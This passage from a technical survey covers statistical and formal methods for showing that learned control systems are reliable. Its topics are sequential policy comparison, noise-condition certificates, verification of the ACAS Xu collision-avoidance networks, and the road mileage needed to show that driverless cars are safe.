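Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this property to compare two policies. In their method, N-SCORE, each round consists of one run of the old policy and one of the new. The evidence for the new policy starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by

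1 + ξ(r_new − r_old),

where r_new and r_old are scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a bet that N-SCORE chooses from the results of earlier rounds. For a 5% limit on false claims of improvement, testing stops when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy scored 0.8 and the old one 0.4 in every round, a constant ξ of 0.5 would multiply the evidence by 1.2 each time, and testing would stop after 17 rounds. If the new policy is no better on average, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The tester also sets a maximum number of rounds, after which the comparison ends undecided.

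Snyder and colleagues applied the method to results from an earlier study. It had compared policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned with policies trained on a single task. There were five simulated tasks, with up to 200 runs per policy, and five real ones, with up to 50. The results recorded success or failure and also gave partial credit for completing each stage of a task. The table shows how many runs each approach would have needed, counting undecided comparisons at the full number:

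| Approach | Simulated runs | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 2,000 | 500 |
| Early stopping, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| Early stopping, partial credit (N-SCORE) | 598 | 286 |
| Early stopping, partial credit (2024 betting method) | 604 | 260 |

N-SCORE with partial credit needed 70% fewer simulated runs and 43% fewer real ones than the fixed plan. These savings depend on how many runs the fixed plan allowed, and Snyder and colleagues describe the choice of 50 real runs as arbitrary. The older betting method did about as well in this comparison. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage when four policies had similar continuous scores in crowd-sourced real-world trials. It separated all four with 1,419 runs, while the older method used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them.

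Partial credit speeds up the comparison because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. On an apple-cutting task, the test found a difference in partial-credit scores after 29 runs per policy, while 50 runs were not enough to show a difference in success rates. But a higher average score does not always mean a higher success rate. A policy that always completes three-quarters of a task never succeeds, yet it scores higher on average than one that finishes 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. A buyer who needs finished tasks should run the test on success rates, even though it will take longer.

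Stopping early also leaves less data for estimating the size of the improvement. That matters if switching policies is expensive, as it was for the advertisers, because the test shows only that the new policy is better on average.

### Certifying several operating conditions at once

A robot that passes its test may later have to work with noisier sensors or weaker motors. GS and colleagues designed *CORE-RL* to map the conditions under which a policy stays reliable. So far, they have tried it only on simulated robots, none of which were arms, but the method would also apply to arms.

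In one task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while limiting its contact with hazards. The researchers combined three levels of sensor noise with three levels of noise in the robot's actions, and ran 10,000 episodes in each of the nine conditions. They certified a condition if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

Nine separate statements, each made at 90% confidence, would all be correct only about 39% of the time if their errors were independent. The Bonferroni correction, which *InvEvolve* used for its ordering rules, divides the permitted error, here 10%, by the number of statements, so each of the nine gets a δ of about 1.1%. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 10%, even if the errors are related.

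The researchers applied the correction to each policy and type of noise separately. A buyer who wants one statement covering four vendors' policies under these nine conditions would have to divide δ by 36.

The best of the four policies in the goal-reaching task had these failure rates:

| Action noise | No sensor noise | Sensor noise 0.05 | Sensor noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
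| 0.05 | 3.1% | 39.7% | 67.3% |
| 0.10 | 3.0% | 39.6% | 68.2% |

Only the three conditions without sensor noise passed. The policy tolerates imprecise movements but fails more than a third of the time at the lowest level of sensor noise tested. Its failure rate at a sensor noise level of 0.01 is unknown, because the certificate covers only the tested conditions, although *CORE-RL* presents them as a region. For the same reason, the certificate doesn't cover conditions that lie between two that passed. A tester could draw the noise level at random for each episode, but this would bound only the average failure rate across the range.

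The map can also have gaps that are due to chance. The policy that narrowly missed the 5% limit in the first section controlled a simulated car with no added noise. With action noise of 0.05, the same policy passed with an upper bound of 4.9%, but its observed failure rate had fallen only from 4.6% to 4.4%, a difference well within chance.

A policy may pass a test because the disturbance was mild. *CORE-RL* also includes small disturbances that it calls adversarial, meaning an attacker might choose them to cause failures. In the goal-reaching task, these left the failure rate at about 3% even at a stated size of 0.06, but random noise of 0.05 raised it to 39%. Either the two scales are not comparable or the attack was weak, so passing this test is poor evidence that the policy would withstand a determined attacker.

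An operator using such a certificate has to know when conditions have left the certified set. For this policy, the operator must monitor the sensors and have a safe response ready for when they become noisy, such as stopping the robot. The certified failure rates are also for a simulated robot, not a real one. Paired real runs could correct them, as in SureSim, but measuring the gap between simulated and real failure rates under one condition would not establish it under the others.

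## Aircraft collision avoidance and proofs about its neural networks

The certificates in the previous section cover only tested conditions. For small neural networks, researchers can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region, including untested ones. The best-known test case for such proofs is a set of 45 networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision.

Large commercial aircraft already carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres. ACAS X is a family of successors that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing in the United States. Its versions have reached different stages:

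- ACAS Xa is for airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes its use in European airspace in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment*, and notes that the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, has adopted it as a standard.
- ACAS Xu is for drones and can recommend turns. It has a published standard too, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), which runs to 1,935 pages.
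- The 45 networks are an early research prototype, which its designers built to replace ACAS Xu's large lookup table. They serve as a benchmark, and results about them do not carry over to the standardised systems.

### A policy computed from a model

The designers of ACAS X modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The state includes the aircraft's relative position, speeds and headings. An algorithm called dynamic programming works backwards from the possible endings to find the best action in each state, and a table stores the results.

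The same kind of model gives a policy's expected performance without any trials. Suppose that at each step a conflict resolves with probability 0.95, continues unchanged with probability 0.04 and ends in a collision with probability 0.01. A collision can happen now, or after the conflict continues, so its total probability p satisfies

p = 0.01 + 0.04p, which gives p = 0.01/0.96 ≈ 1.04%.

If the chance of a collision at each step is 0.02 and the chance of resolution 0.94, the result doubles to 2.08%.

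A larger model has one such equation for each state. Programs called probabilistic model checkers solve these equations together and can also find the policy with the lowest collision probability. Suppose that turning at every step would cut the chance of a collision per step from 0.01 to 0.002, with the difference going to resolution. The chance of a collision over the whole encounter would fall to 0.21%. But each turn requires an alert, and ACAS X's designers wanted to avoid unnecessary alerts. An encounter lasts 1/0.96 ≈ 1.04 steps on average, and turning prevents about 0.0083 collisions per encounter, so turning is worthwhile only if a collision counts as at least 125 times as bad as one alert.

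These answers are exact only for the model. If the figure of 0.01 came from 10 collisions in 1,000 observed steps, the exact binomial method would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%. The collision probability could then be 1.8% instead of 1.04%, even if the rest of the model were correct.

### Encounter simulations and risk ratios

Assessors therefore also test the policy in simulations more detailed than the model that produced it. They draw encounters from statistical models of how real aircraft manoeuvre, and add errors in sensing and in the response to advice. They count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without enough vertical separation. The risk ratio is the number of these events with the system divided by the number without it, over the same encounters.

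*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters. A later study simulated the same number for a neural network version and found a near-collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. If each encounter counted equally, that would be about 150 near-collisions, enough to estimate the probability to within about 16% at 95% confidence. The choice of encounter model could easily affect the estimate more than this sampling error does. A ratio computed for one region's traffic may not hold in another's, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic partnership, developed a framework for assessing whether ACAS Xa is acceptable in Europe.

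A risk ratio can also hide collisions that the system causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3,000 encounters end in a near-collision without the system and 150 do with it. The ratio is 0.05 whether the system failed to prevent all 150, or failed to prevent 100 and caused the other 50. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) raises this objection to the metric and reports an example found by analyzing the 45 networks. Reporting the collisions that the system causes separately would answer the objection.

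The ratio is not a collision rate, so comparing a system with a target such as one failure in a billion hours (discussed in the next section) also requires knowing how often encounters occur.

### How Reluplex proves a property

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five recommendations: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the recommendation with the lowest score.

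Each network has 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is active) and 0 otherwise (inactive). When we know which units are active, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can check whether any input in a region breaks a rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of active and inactive units, too many to check one by one.

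A smaller network shows how to avoid checking them all. It has one input x between −1 and 2, two units, and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

The aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1. The ranges of the two units are not enough, because h₁ can reach 2 and h₂ can be 0, which would allow y = 2. So the proof splits on whether h₂ is active:

- If h₂ is inactive, x is at most 1. Then h₁ is at most 1, and so is y.
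- If h₂ is active, x is at least 1, so h₁ must be active too. Then y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is at most 1.

There are four combinations of active and inactive units, but one split proves the property for every x in the range. Testing individual inputs would not prove it, however many were tested.

Reluplex automates this reasoning. It searches for an input that breaks the property, at first allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, and then fixes these inconsistencies one at a time. If it has fixed the same unit five times, it splits the search into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, and Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of the units. If every case leads to a contradiction, no input breaks the property.

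They checked ten properties, with these results:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, clear of conflict is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never clear of conflict | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
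| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in a particular region | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advice is clear of conflict or another weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

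A network can violate a property because the specification is too strict. This happened with the 35 failures of property 2, which turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, however, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

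### Proved properties and unsafe flight

Properties 3 and 4 guarantee a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, but not that the turn is early enough or that the advice a few seconds later won't reverse it. Those depend on how the aircraft moves and on every later recommendation, so the proof has to cover the networks and the aircraft together, which engineers call closed-loop analysis.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows advice instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Their method starts from collisions and works backwards:

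1. Round the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, and running them on each input shows what they will advise.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small groups.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Keep only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
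4. Repeat until no positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.

If no group leads back outside the range, the rounded system is safe. If one does, there is a path from a safe distance to a collision, and replaying that path without rounding shows whether the original networks also fail.

The first attempt used 1.27 million groups and usually found a failure within a minute. The original networks failed too. In one case, a slow drone began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

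Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than airliners normally cruise, with the intruder flying at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The original networks allowed a collision when the drone flew at 964 feet per second, just below that range. Bak and Tran also proved safety for one fixed pair of low speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs cover only the networks with rounded inputs. They also cover only collisions present at one-second checks, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second.

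The analysis does not show that compression caused all these failures, because the researchers studied the networks and not the table that the networks imitate. The slow drone might have needed a longer detection range whether it used the table or the networks. Another case looks more like a fault of the networks' design. An angle jumped from −180° to 180° as the intruder crossed directly behind the drone, and the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision.

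Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches would contain none. By the 3/n rule, a batch with no collisions correctly shows that the collision rate is below 2 in a million. But that rate is an average over random encounters, so a low rate doesn't rule out a particular combination of speeds and angles that always ends in a collision.

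No system could prevent every collision with a faster intruder that was trying to hit the drone. A requirement of zero collisions must therefore include limits on what the intruder can do, while a risk ratio requires only probabilities for its behaviour. The two kinds of evidence are useful together because a proof or a backward search can find failures that the system causes, and simulation can estimate how much those failures matter in ordinary traffic.

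One proposed repair, called a Safety Net, keeps part of the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes it as dividing the possible inputs into boxes along the table's grid lines. A verification program checks whether the network's possible advice in each box agrees with the table's, and the system uses the table where the check fails. This can prove that compression did no harm, but any faults in the table remain.

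### Rounding and sensor errors

A proof about a neural network normally assumes that the network's calculations are exact, but computers round them. Reluplex also rounds, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error regularly and resets its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them. The computer on the aircraft may also round differently from the one that ran the proof, which could change the advice when two scores are almost equal.

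Sensor errors are usually much larger. If a sensor puts the intruder in the wrong place, the network may give correct advice for a situation that doesn't exist. One test is whether the advice stays the same when no input changes by more than some amount δ (here a distance, not a chance of error). Katz and colleagues ran this test on one network at five input points. At three of them, the advice was stable up to δ = 0.1, in the units of the network's inputs, and the slowest of these proofs took four hours. At the other two, it was stable at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

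Stability at five points is little evidence that the rest of the network is stable. Any system that advises left for some inputs and right for others must have inputs where a tiny change switches the advice. Whether such a switch is dangerous depends on what happens next, so the closed-loop analysis should include sensor errors too. An earlier analysis of a simplified system, Horizontal CAS, could allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots. That analysis took 227 hours of processor time for a single pair of aircraft speeds. Bak and Tran needed about a minute for the same speeds with larger networks, but assumed perfect sensors.

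If the probabilities of different inputs are known, researchers can also bound the chance of bad advice instead of ruling it out. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this for property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks. But the paper describes the property as requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the best option, whereas the original requires that it never be the worst, so even a correct bound for the property as described may be useless to a pilot.

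### Network verification in 2026

Verification programs have become much faster since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results of a yearly contest between them, held since 2020, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition splits the ten ACAS Xu properties into 186 separate questions, because it checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three programs answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding violations in the other 47.

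The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on each unit's output, passes them through the network, and splits the problem when the limits are too loose. It runs these calculations on graphics processors. Its results on five of the benchmarks show that a network's size is only part of the difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
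| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possibilities than a large region of airspace. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but their calculations are harder to bound. They have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible. The control benchmark comes closest to closed-loop analysis because it builds the system's motion into the network and covers every state within set limits, but its systems have at most six state variables.

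Verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer in the main part of the competition, including the winner, which gave one. Ladner and colleagues can usually detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted them, but the benchmark's designers had removed cases where they could easily find a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to catch. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

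The organisers want programs to eventually produce proofs that others can check. This matters more as the programs become harder to review. Vibecheck, which came second overall with no recorded errors, is largely the work of an AI coding assistant that two researchers directed over two months.

The organisers also tightened the rules on rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that only nearly met the conditions, so two programs could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. A counterexample must now use an input that meets the conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another program's proof.

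### What EASA asks of learned components

A regulator has to consider more than a network's mathematical properties. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The evidence includes:

- defined requirements, with verification that the system meets them
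- tests of robustness
- data that represent the operational domain, with controls on how developers collect and label them
- control over changes to the system, and monitoring of its performance in use
- a clear link to the safety assessment of the aircraft.

Change control and monitoring address two assumptions from the first section, that the policy is fixed and that the distribution stays the same. The link to the aircraft's safety assessment matters because a network can meet its own requirements while the aircraft remains unsafe, as the collisions Bak and Tran found illustrate.

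EASA's rules for AI are still in development. The agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal gives general guidance for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). An unsupervised drone that followed a network's advice would fit neither level. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the guidance to particular areas of aviation.

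A developer who wanted approval for the 45 networks would first have to declare their operational domain. If it included the full range of speeds, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, the developer would have to fix or justify the collisions that Bak and Tran found. One of their proofs would cover the drone if it were restricted to speeds above 1,000 feet per second and the networks' inputs were rounded. The developer would still need evidence about imperfect sensors and intruders that turn.

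## Driverless cars and the miles needed to show rare crashes

The aircraft proofs in the previous section involved a handful of variables and an intruder that flew straight. City traffic includes pedestrians, cyclists, roadworks and other drivers, and nobody has a mathematical description of it that would support a similar proof. Developers can instead drive the cars and count the crashes, but fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a test fleet could take decades to provide enough evidence.

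### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate is no higher. They treated each mile as an independent trial, so the formula behind the 3/n rule in the first section applies. With the human death rate and δ = 0.05, it gives

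n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required miles. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but even a 100-car fleet was larger than any known at the time.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A car twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of finishing without a death. Even a car ten times as safe would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

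A post on the blog Driverless Future objects that the human rate counts deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. It cites 35,091 deaths and 32,166 fatal crashes. Counting crashes would lower the human rate and raise the required distance to about 300 million miles, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, found that fleets in California, the United States and China would need only millions of miles to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes. By the formula above, five million miles without a death are still consistent with 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. The two calculations must therefore test different claims or use different assumptions.

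### Showing an improvement

Showing that driverless cars are safer than people takes far more driving. Let H be the human death rate per mile and λ the lower rate of the driverless cars. Over n miles, the cars average λn deaths, with a standard deviation of about √(λn). For the result to be statistically significant at 95% confidence, the number of deaths must be at least 1.645 standard deviations below Hn. An average result meets this condition when

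n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))².

If the cars are 20% safer, n is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the cars 43. But about half the time, the cars will have more deaths than their average, and the test will miss the improvement. An 80% chance of detecting it requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars. If the cars are only 5% safer, the same chance requires 215 billion miles.

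Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and for crashes of all kinds:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

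A large fleet can therefore gather evidence about injuries long before it can gather evidence about deaths. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate. A car could avoid almost all minor collisions at junctions and still make rare fatal mistakes at high speed.

### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that the car does not change during the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires the test miles behind a reliability claim to come from the same software version. Strictly speaking, every update resets the count to zero. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving around the clock would cover about 180 million miles in a month, so a company that updated that fleet's software monthly would not reach 275 million miles on any one version.

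An update can introduce a new fault, although most updates change little and discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

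Reliability growth models are meant to use the earlier evidence by extrapolating the trend in reliability as developers find and fix faults. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight such models to 51 months of tests by Waymo, Google's former driverless-car project. The tests included 528 disengagements, in which control passes to the human safety driver. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

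Such forecasts can help a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe. The latest update may have made the car much worse, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure. Fewer disengagements may also mean that safety drivers have become less attentive.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem decades earlier with aircraft software. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is about 270 times stricter than the human death rate on American roads, which is about one per 3.7 million hours of driving at an average of 25 miles per hour. Even if each system just met the aircraft requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood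 and Strigini.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Growth models, which project a program's future reliability from its record of repairs, may not shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs become harder to find as the program improves.

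Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as having a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the test, and the posterior is the distribution after it. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, they derived a simple result. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

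t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free run of the same length is therefore only 50%. An observer must see a billion hours without failure to have even 50% confidence in a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini found that the other kinds of evidence that could fill this gap are weak. If a development method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next system fails is still 1/12, or about 8%. Mathematical proofs can contain errors and cover only a model of the system, as in the aircraft case. A short test can support a claim of extreme reliability only if the observer already had strong reasons to believe it.

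### How much depends on the prior

Conservative Bayesian inference makes those prior reasons explicit. An assessor rarely knows enough to choose a complete prior distribution, but may be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to driverless cars. Let ε be the target death rate per mile, θ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p the rate that the assessor wants to rule out exceeding. The least favourable prior for a clean test puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Cars in the first group are then as bad as the assessor's statement allows, and those in the second are the unsafe cars most likely to pass the test. After n miles without a death, the odds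 that the true rate is at most p are

C / (1 − C) = θ / (1 − θ) · e^((p − ε)n),

where C is the assessor's confidence after the test. Solving for n gives the number of miles needed.

In their example, p is the human rate and the target ε is a hundred times lower. The formula gives these distances for C = 95%:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
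|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues highlight 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND requirement. But the last row shows how much this result depends on the prior. An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the car is extremely safe needs no road test to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

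RAND's 95% is an ordinary confidence level, not the probability that this particular car is safe enough. The Bayesian 95% is that probability, given the prior and the test results, so it may be wrong if the prior is wrong.

The best basis for a strong prior would be a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that can bring the car to a stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) also gives a reason to discount confident predictions, observing that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong.

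If one death occurs during the test, the requirement with 90% prior confidence rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The exact version of the RAND calculation would require about 435 million. The gap between these two figures comes mostly from the lowest death rate that the prior treats as possible. Zhao and colleagues set this minimum at one death per million billion miles, and a car that safe would be very unlikely to have a death during the test. Raising the minimum to one per thousand billion miles reduces the requirement to about 920 million.

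The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. A safety monitor can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is, and a log may record only that the monitor failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that data without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

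### Reusing miles from another season or city

The same approach can count earlier driving as partial evidence of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines how many new miles a car must drive after a move to another city or a software update, if the assessor is fairly confident that the change did not make the car less safe.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through an example in which a driverless car goes from winter to summer driving in one city. The software stays the same, but difficult conditions fall from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. For each season, the assessor also has 80% prior confidence that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 traffic scenarios.

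In this example, the claim is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 summer ones would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the remaining doubt is mostly about whether winter evidence applies to summer, which more winter driving cannot settle. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave simultaneous software changes to future work.

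### Simulating dangerous situations more often

Most simulated miles, like most real ones, are uneventful. Rare-event simulation therefore makes dangerous situations more common and then reweights the results with importance weights, as in the advertising case.

Suppose, with invented figures, that another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of those. The overall crash rate is one in a million encounters, so observing about 100 crashes takes 100 million ordinary simulations. A tester can instead make half of the simulated encounters dangerous. Each of those then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 simulations, there will be about 10,000 dangerous encounters and 100 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is

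100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = one in a million.

The estimate is about as precise as before but takes 5,000 times fewer simulations.

This works only if the tester knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also has an unexpected fault that causes a crash in one of every million ordinary encounters. The true crash rate is then about two in a million. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 ordinary encounters in the simulation would trigger the fault, so the tester would probably report half the true rate.

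Real traffic also involves many vehicles making decisions over many seconds. Multiplying a weight for every decision produces the enormous values that made long advertising sequences hard to evaluate. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by changing the other vehicles' behaviour only at critical moments. The rest of the time they drive normally, so those decisions have a weight of 1. A neural network learns when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative, and its training leaves out the uneventful moments.

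"Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles" (2023) describes tests of a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with computer-simulated traffic around it. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If a thousandfold gain applied to the RAND calculation, the 275 million miles required would fall to 275,000. But the experiments measured crash rates in modelled traffic, and the speed-up does not show that the model matches real roads.

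That assumption is the main weakness. If dangerous cut-ins happen twice as often in reality as in the model, the estimate in the example is half what it should be. Salako and Muhammad note that these methods typically need validated models. In a later paper, *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (2023), the same research group trained simulated drivers to reproduce the crashes and near misses of real traffic, as well as normal driving. This reduces the problem, but checking the frequency of the rarest events still takes a lot of real data. The simulated drivers must also respond realistically to a driverless car, which may behave unlike the human drivers in the recordings.

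### Waymo's record

Most of the evidence about real crashes came after deployment began. By 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes. A trained operator was almost always at the wheel. According to Kalra and Paddock, this was too little driving to compare injuries or deaths with those of human drivers. In 2020, Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix.

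*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those with any reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%).

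This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the national rate would average only 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. Waymo's total reached 127 million miles by September 2025, over which human drivers would average 1.4 deaths. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has repeatedly raised the same objection to claims that driverless cars save lives.

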